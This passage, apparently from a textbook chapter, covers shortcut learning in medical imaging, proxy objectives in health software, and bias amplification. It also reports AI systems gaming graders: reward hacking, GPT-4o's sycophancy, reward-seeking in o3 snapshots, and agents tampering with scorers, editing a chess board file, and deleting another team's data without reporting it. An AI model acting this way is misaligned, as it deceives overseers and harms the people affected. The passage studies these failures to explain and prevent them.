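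Later studies found the drain problem in other models. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a model trained on another large collection, CheXpert, had an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined a newer model trained on images and text together. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the model's confidence in that diagnosis was higher when a drain was present.

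Researchers had noticed that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women, and the drain shortcut probably explains most of this gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) confirmed the gap on ordinary data, where drains are more common in one sex than in the other, but found no significant difference once the data were balanced for drains.

### Hospitals and scanners as cues

A shortcut may be invisible to people. Laboratories differ slightly in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, and these differences leave traces in every image. This matters for pathology's *foundation models*, large networks trained on millions of tissue images, which other developers use as the base for diagnostic tools. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 of these models on a new benchmark, PathoROB, which contains about 100,000 small patches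 of tissue from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes.

All 20 models had robustness problems. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, the models' internal features were enough to identify a patch's hospital with 88–98% accuracy. PathoROB also gives each model a *robustness index*, which depends on whether the images the model represents as similar share a tissue type or only a hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

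A model's features can reveal which hospital an image came from, but a diagnostic tool built on the model won't necessarily use that information. Using it improves the tool's accuracy in training only if some hospitals supplied more cancerous tissue than others. In one of BIFOLD's examples, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), traced mistakes in classifying cancer to images of other cancer types from the same centre. The company Aignostics, which took part in PathoROB, has an interest in the subject because it uses the benchmark to promote its own newer model, but the data and code are public.

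Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, measured how much different cues can harm a model's performance. They trained models to tell whether a slice of a breast MRI scan contains a tumour, using scans from over 900 patients. For each cue, they arranged the training and validation data so that the cue predicted the answer perfectly. In one version, all the slices with tumours came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all the slices without tumours came from 3-tesla scanners. The final test used randomly chosen patients, for whom the cue did not help predict the answer.

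With the scanner cue, two standard networks reached 99% accuracy on the validation data but only 52% and 55% on the test data, which is close to guessing. People can't tell the two kinds of scan apart by eye. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same result. The patient's ethnicity, menopausal status and type of surgery did far less harm as cues, with test accuracies between 69% and 77%. Networks trained on random splits reached 77% or more, even with only 150 patients. The experiment used perfect correlations, which are much stronger than most real ones. It shows that a network can score 99% on validation data without having learned anything about tumours, and that networks don't always pick up the cues people worry about most.

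### Remedies for a known shortcut

Most remedies need *group labels*, which record for each image both the disease and the shortcut.

| Remedy | How it works | Needs shortcut labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Repeats images from rare groups until all groups are equally common | Yes |
| Worst-group training (Group DRO) | Gives more weight to groups with a high loss | Yes |
| Last-layer retraining | Refits only the final layer, on a small balanced set | Yes, for that set |
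| Projection | Removes the shortcut's direction from the model's internal activity | Yes, for a sample |
| Sensitivity penalty | Raises the loss when the output depends on that direction | Yes, for a sample |
| Counterfactual correction | Adds altered images that fooled the model, with an expert's labels | No, but needs the expert |

Such labels are often missing. CheXpert, for instance, has no official record of drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second model to detect them. That model had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of 60 images. The paper then discarded every image for which that model's prediction was uncertain.

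Even with perfect labels, the first three remedies depend on having enough images in the rare groups. In the invented test set above, two groups have 40 images each. If a training set had the same make-up, rebalancing would show the model each of those images 19 times, and a large network could memorise them. Worst-group training, like importance weighting, does little for a network that already fits every training image. Last-layer retraining would have only 160 images, because it cuts every group to the size of the smallest. It also assumes that the earlier layers have learned to recognise the lung. None of the three can help when a group has no images, as in SpurBreast.

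*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares rebalancing with methods that change the model. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in data where the diagnosis was correlated with the patient's sex. Several of the methods divided the model's internal activity into two parts, one for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalised any statistical dependence between them. Combining this separation with rebalancing gave the best results and took about as much computation as rebalancing alone. Every method used labels for the shortcut.

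Removing a cue can also remove real signal. Projection replaces the internal activity z with

z − ((z − m)·v)v

where v is a direction of length 1 along which the activity changes when a drain is present, and m is the average activity for images without one. If the direction that indicates a collapsed lung is at right angles to v, the disease signal survives intact. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, only 60% of its length remains. Delzer and Bender warn that such overlap is likely when the dataset is small. Projection also applies to every image, so it can harm predictions for patients who never had a drain.

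Pathology models seem to lose little when they are trained to ignore differences in staining and scanning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained models this way, and their robustness index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366, levelling off near 0.9. On one of the data sources, the models became only slightly worse at grouping tissue of the same class.

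Sometimes the cue is partly legitimate. D'Amour and colleagues examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, including the time of day of each blood test. The timing reflects hospital routine, which differs between institutions, so a model that relies on it may fail elsewhere. But kidney function also varies over the day, and doctors order extra tests for patients they are worried about, so a model that ignored the timing would lose some information about the patient.

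In Delzer and Bender's comparison of five methods, those based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than worst-group training and last-layer retraining. The most consistent was counterfactual correction, in which a program alters each image just enough to change the model's answer. If drawing in a drain changes the answer for an X-ray from "healthy" to "collapsed lung", an expert notes that the lung is still healthy, and the altered image is added to the training data with the label "healthy". This adds examples to rare groups, even those that had none. Bender helped to develop the method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The method also requires an expert to judge a large number of altered images. Researchers can use an unbiased model in place of the expert, but a hospital that had such a model could use it instead of correcting the biased one.

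Delzer and Bender also found that the usual way of choosing a remedy's settings, picking those that do best on validation data, is unreliable when a rare group has only a handful of validation images. The group's score is then mostly luck. With 40 images, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of 12 points either way.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

Testing a model at another hospital can reveal a shortcut that works only where the model was trained. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and could confirm an independent external test in only 24.5% of them. Even an external test would probably not expose a model that recognises collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them, because other hospitals use drains too.

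Another approach is to search the model's errors for a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by the model's internal features, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one, so a doctor looking through both would have a good chance of noticing the difference. The same method was little use on a collection of bone X-rays, because metal hardware, which made abnormal images much easier to classify, was about equally common in both clusters. Delzer and Bender tested a more elaborate version that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each decision. It struggled with complex cues and very small groups.

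In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the company Goodfire, used a language model to look for shortcuts. They trained a classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5, without access to drain labels, then described what each feature responded to and rated from 0 to 10 how irrelevant it was to the diagnosis. It gave 38 features a score of 8 or more. Some responded to drains and others to heart-monitor leads, printed text or the edges of the image. The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty for depending on those features.

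Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Several versions of the new method matched or exceeded the balanced result. That is impressive for data in which the labels alone give no reason to prefer the lung to the drain, but the method still relied on some drain labels. The researchers used them to choose its settings and to assemble 600 further X-rays in which all four combinations of disease and drain were equally common. They used this set to locate the shortcut's direction, and it would be impossible to assemble if drains and collapsed lungs always occurred together.

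The test set was also small, with 25 patients in each group, so an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Taking the lowest of four noisy scores also biases the result downward, through the same selection effect that inflates the score of the best of many models. If a classifier were right 66% of the time in every group, its expected worst-group score would be about 56%.

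In the same paper's experiments with photographs of birds, the shortcut was the background, land or water. When the researchers penalised one fixed direction in a network that was still training, the network came to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not cover. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

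## Objectives that differ from what is wanted

*Objective misspecification* means that the quantity a system learns to predict or maximise differs from what its designers want. The X-ray classifiers, by contrast, had a sensible target, the diagnosis of a collapsed lung, but relied on a bad cue for it, the presence of chest drains. A system with a misspecified objective can learn its target almost perfectly and still fail. More data and a better model don't help, since they only bring the system closer to the wrong target.

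When designers choose a wrong target, it is usually because their data doesn't record what they want, such as good health or a helpful answer, and seldom because they were careless. They instead use a *proxy target*, a measurable stand-in.

### Medical cost in place of medical need

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. This care is expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools. Unusually for outside researchers, they had access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

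They studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, while a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores. The software did not use race as an input.

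The gap arose because the software predicted a patient's medical costs for the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care cost $1,801 a year less for Black patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to earlier research for other explanations. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some Black patients trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them.

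When a programme selects patients by cost, a group that spends less per illness must be sicker to qualify. Suppose that one group spends $2,000 a year per illness and another spends 70% as much, or $1,400. If the programme admits everyone whose costs reach $10,000, a patient from the first group needs 5 illnesses to qualify and a patient from the second needs 7.1. At any cost threshold, the second group needs 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much illness, or 43% more. A model that predicted costs perfectly would not change this gap. On the same assumptions, the 26% gap that the researchers measured would correspond to a group that spends 79% as much.

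Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more on average ($8,442 against $7,540). Average spending alone would not have exposed the problem, because the higher figure for Black patients might look like generous treatment.

### What a different target changes

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same inputs, each with a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

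| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well at finding patients with high costs and patients with many conditions, so comparing their accuracy would have shown little difference between them. Yet the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

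The paper's abstract gives a larger effect, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which a real model would have to predict. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new target can do by itself. (A count of conditions is also a proxy, since it gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one.)

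Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and picking those predicted to be sickest in each band, 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of this reduction was inevitable, because the new target included illness, which the measure of bias counts. Still, the fix needed no new inputs and no special fairness technique. It helped that the records of both cost and illness were usable, which is not the case when the recorded outcomes are less accurate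 for one group (*label bias*).

### Strong selection on an imperfect score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, a *grader* gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Unlike a cost model, which only has to match its proxy, such a system in effect searches for whatever raises the reward, including actions that the grader scores too highly by mistake.

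Suppose that a grader gives each answer a score s = v + e, where v is the answer's true quality and e is the grader's error. If both follow bell curves around zero and are independent, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

If quality and error have equal variance, an answer with score s has an expected true quality of s/2, so on average half of any apparent gain is error. The best-scoring of 100 answers will have a score of about 3.5, in units of the standard deviation of true quality, and a true quality of about 1.8. Selection improves quality, but by less than the score suggests, as also happens when builders pick the best of 20 models by test score.

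The outcome is worse if a few answers fool the grader completely. Suppose one answer in 100 gets the highest possible score but has only average quality (v = 0). The more answers there are, the more likely it is that they include one of these, which then wins.

| Answers compared | Chance that a cheat wins | True quality of the winner, no cheats possible | True quality of the winner, with cheats |
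|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 99% | 2.15 | 0.01 |

Selecting answers by their score improves them at first, but too much selection ruins them even as the score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, and each round makes high-scoring types of answer more common in the next. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for getting a high reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task.

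### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some of the reward used to train chatbots comes from users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

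OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A small change in the weights can make training encourage flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that flattery lowers an answer's score by 1 point on the main signal and raises it by 3 points on the user-feedback signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, so training discourages it. If the weights shift to 0.7 and 0.3, the change becomes −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2, and training encourages it.

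Before release, OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, showed no serious problem. A small number of users tried the new version in an *A/B test* and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

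The A/B test was almost certain to favor the update, because it measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A test can reveal a flaw in a proxy only if it measures something other than that proxy. The offline evaluations measured other things, but they didn't cover flattery well enough to catch it, so the experts were the only remaining check.

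OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

### Why guessing pays

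A benchmark's scoring rule can also become an objective, because developers compare their models by benchmark scores and work to raise them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. In one example, a leading open model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

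Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. The result holds even if the text contains no errors.

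Later training fails to teach language models to say "I don't know". "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes this to how benchmarks are scored. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

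Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the question states openly. An answer then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Two hypothetical models both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. On each of the other 400, their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. One model abstains on those questions and the other guesses, which on average gives it 100 more correct answers and 300 false ones.

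| Marking | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction | 600 | 700 |
| t = 50% | 600 | 400 |
| t = 75% | 600 | −200 |

Kalai and colleagues answer several objections. Web search lets a model look up what it never learned, but sometimes the search finds nothing, and then a guess still scores better than saying "I don't know". Specialised hallucination tests already exist, but a model that abstains gains on those few tests and loses on almost all the others, so the main benchmarks have to change. Any particular threshold is arbitrary, but they reply that this matters little if the instructions state it, because the same model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting when it abstains. They concede that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are crude, since a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten.

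Another complaint concerns what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement contained in the source of the training documents. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem because it separates valid statements from errors regardless of whether the training text includes them.

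A bigger difficulty is that the deduction works only if the model's estimate of p is good. A model might be "90% sure" of answers that are right 60% of the time. At a threshold of 75%, its estimate implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, so it answers, but it actually loses an average of 0.6. The new marking would reveal this model's overconfidence without making it more truthful. The argument is also about incentives, and the paper contains no experiment in which changing the marking made a model hallucinate less. Still, it seems right that a developer who wants fewer hallucinations shouldn't choose between models by a score that rewards hallucination.

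### Models that learn to please the grader

A model that can work out how its grader operates may start to aim at the grader's approval directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking* and define it by cause and effect: a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. ("Belief" here means information that the model acts on.)

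Ordinary tests can't detect it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same things. Stating a different preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, since the model may take it for a test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model had learned:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and some other authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In one version, the grader likes a compact way of building lists in Python and users like explicit loops.
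2. A language model turned this into thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts, and the researchers trained a copy of the tested model on them.
3. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the compact style.

If the copies follow the grader's supposed preferences in both worlds, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

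They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to grow during training, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. In versions trained to reward-hack, the shift was 86 points.

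These snapshots aren't the version of o3 that the public used, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. They also suspect that training on documents about honesty makes a model more honest in general. But both copies were trained on such documents, so this can't easily explain the difference between 87% and 9%.

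Reward-seeking is harder to remove than a shortcut like the chest drain. Developers can counter the drain shortcut by adding X-rays in which the drain and the disease don't occur together. If they add new training tasks to catch a reward-seeking model, it can predict what the grader will reward there too. It then gets full marks, so training doesn't correct the reward-seeking.

### How often agents cheat

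An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

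| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. A model can evidently be highly capable without cheating often, since the one that cheated least is among the strongest available. The cheating rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold, which suggests that a developer's choices matter a lot.

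The absolute rates mean less because they depend on the scenarios. They may also depend on whether a model recognises the test, as peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggested. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which should at least keep them out of training data. It funds the public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

### Whether cheating is still an accident

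*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade Research told o3 to win a game against a chess engine that it could not beat. In 88% of runs, the model interfered with the software, for example by editing the file that stored the board. It never won fairly. Ward argues that "nothing malfunctioned" because the model pursued the objective it had. The instruction to win left out the rules of chess, just as the health software left out illness.

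*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that explicit prohibitions reduced cheating among 22 models on security exercises from 33.0% to 8.5%. Much of the cheating was thus due to incomplete instructions, but some was not. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or if the rules explicitly forbid it. A clearer rule would hardly have helped in an example described in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, where GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway.

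One can still call this an accident, but the mistake happened earlier, in training. The model's objectives include the reward used to train it as well as the instruction for a task. If the grader missed cheats and rewarded them, the model learned what its developers rewarded rather than what they wanted. No person set out to cause the result, so it is a non-adversarial failure under the definition used so far. The model isn't an adversary in NIST's sense either, because that covers only people and their organisations.

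The label "non-adversarial" is less helpful to someone designing a test. An agent that looks for gaps in the grader will find rare ones that random trials miss, as a spammer would. It therefore makes sense to build the grader as if it faced an adversary, even though nobody intends harm.

Cheating also spreads between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work, which is unsurprising because that instruction practically invites cheating. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents with that experience cheated again, compared with 32% of those without it. Rejecting the cheat offered only limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated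 after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. A developer who catches a cheat therefore also has to keep it out of the records that other agents read.

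## How models reproduce and amplify biases in their data

The software that ranked patients by medical cost treated Black patients unfairly because its designers had chosen a poor target. A model with a sensible target can be just as unfair if its training data are biased. Such biases arise in several ways, and a remedy for one kind may not fix another.

### Where the bias comes from

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces harmful results to particular steps in building a model. One source it identifies is *historical bias*, which occurs when the records are accurate but describe an unjust world. Suppose a company has always paid women 10% less than men for the same work and now trains a program on its payroll data to suggest salaries. Even if the data is accurate, the program will still suggest 10% less for women.

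*Representation bias* occurs when a sample contains too few members of some group. African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major text datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). One reason is that the filters used to clean these datasets remove a disproportionate share of it. Adding data from the underrepresented group helps with this kind of bias.

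*Aggregation bias* comes from using one model for groups that differ. Suppose a blood marker runs from 0 to 10, with patients spread evenly over the range. In group A, which includes 90% of patients, everyone above 6 is ill. In group B, everyone above 4 is ill. A model given only the marker makes the fewest mistakes with a cut-off of 6, but it misses a third of the ill patients in group B. Adding more patients in the same proportions would not move the cut-off, but including each patient's group as an input would fix the problem.

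The fourth source is label bias, which means uneven errors in the recorded outcomes. In the framework, label bias is part of "measurement bias", which also includes poor proxies, such as using arrests to measure crime or prescribed painkillers to measure pain.

### Why a held-out test can't reveal label bias

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 residents, and 20% of residents in each commit one offence a year. The police record half the offences in North but only a quarter of those in South.

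| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who commit an offence | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Recorded offences | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) |
| Risk that a perfect learner reports | 10% | 5% |
| Rate in a held-out test from the same records | 10% | 5% |

The model predicts that people in North are twice as likely to offend. This is false, but the test appears to confirm it. The more accurate model looks worse on the test, as it did with the clinic whose doctors overlooked a disease in one ethnic group. A model that gave everyone the true risk of 20% would have an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.26 for the biased model.

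Collecting more police records would not reveal the true offence rate, because the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of offences that the police record. A recorded rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 20% with half of the offences recorded, or a true rate of 10% with all of them recorded. To estimate the true rate, a team needs outside information, such as an anonymous survey about offending. Suppose the recorded rates are 10% in the North district and 5% in the South, and the survey shows that the police record half of the offences in North and a quarter in South. Dividing each recorded rate by the share recorded gives a true rate of 20% in both districts. If the police also treat people within a district differently, this correction is accurate only for the district average.

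### How a model makes a bias stronger

A model can also produce a stronger bias than its data contain, which researchers call *bias amplification*. The simplest cause is that many systems have to give a single answer. Suppose 67% of the people cooking in a set of training photos are women, and a new photo shows only a pair of hands at a stove. A well-trained model gives "woman" a probability of 67%. If it has to choose, it picks "woman" for every photo that unclear, so a 67/33 split in the data becomes 100/0 in the output for those photos.

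If 67% of the people in a set of photos are women and the photos contain no useful evidence of gender, always answering "woman" gives the highest accuracy, 67%. Answering "woman" at random in 67% of cases would match the data's proportions but would be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Clear photos cause no amplification, because the model can tell whether they show a man or a woman. If half the photos are clear and half contain no useful evidence, the model's output will be 83.5% women.

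*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured bias amplification in a system that described photographs of 212 activities. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training photos but only 16% in the system's descriptions of new photos. On average, the bias grew by 5.0 percentage points for activities, and by 3.6 points in a second system that recognised objects. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but the bias grew by 7.2 points for those that were strongly biased in the training data.

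Zhao and colleagues then forced the system's overall proportions to stay near those in the training data. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%. The correction is designed only to match the training data's proportions, so even a perfect version would raise that share no higher than 33%.

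In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested when amplification happens by turning some images into photographic negatives to create artificial groups. They varied how closely being a negative was linked to the correct label. The networks consistently amplified the bias except when there was no link, and so nothing to amplify, or a perfect link, when the bias was already at its maximum.

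The smallest and largest networks amplified the bias more than medium-sized ones did. Hall and colleagues suspect that small networks depend on the easiest cue, while large ones have enough capacity to learn the group as well as the real answer and use the group to become more confident. Networks trained on very small or very large datasets amplified the bias less. Early in training, the bias grew strongly if the group was easier to recognise than the right answer, and weakened if the group was harder to recognise. This fits the example of the X-ray models, which learned to recognise chest drains because they were easier to see than collapsed lungs. The most accurate setting was not the one that amplified the bias least, so developers who tune only for accuracy may end up with more bias than necessary. Because the groups were artificial and the images tiny, the directions of these effects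 are more informative than their sizes.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This method, the *correspondence audit*, also works on language models and is much cheaper to run on them.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job advertisements. The models answered yes or no to offering each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the applicant with a typically White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all 24,024 pairs. An earlier field experiment with 108 large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

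Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names by between 0.6 and 3.0 points, and the other six showed no significant gap after correction for the number of models tested. Gender followed a similar pattern, with GPT-3.5 favouring men by 1.9 points and most later models favouring women, one of them by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that newer training methods caused it. But the older generation consists of a single model, so the study is much better evidence about the later models than about a trend.

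Gaps can be larger when the task looks more like real recruitment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed that several leading models showed little bias on simple prompts that told them not to discriminate. They then kept those instructions and added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. Membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college could have a similar effect, even without a name to indicate race. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications that did not reveal the bias.

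Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no demographic effects in five newer models. They put 40 pairs of first and last names on otherwise identical files for hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked the models to rate, accept or rank the applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a tiny difference in the same direction as in the other two studies. Being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect.

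These results conflict less than they appear to, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts. No study has yet shown that the newest models stay even-handed when a recruiter adds a page about company culture to the prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is also stronger for hiring than for the other two tasks, where their rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one reported earlier for charitable aid.

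Their study also shows how easily an audit can go wrong. When the models were given the same application under four names side by side, they ranked all four equal every time, so an audit of this kind would have given every model a perfect score. The researchers then asked what the request was for, and 89% of the models' answers described it as a test of fairness. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of differing quality, only 2% of answers mentioned fairness.

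A model can also treat groups equally and still make bad decisions. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. When the two résumés were most alike, many models picked the better candidate less than 90% of the time.

### Dialect, and what counts as a sign of race

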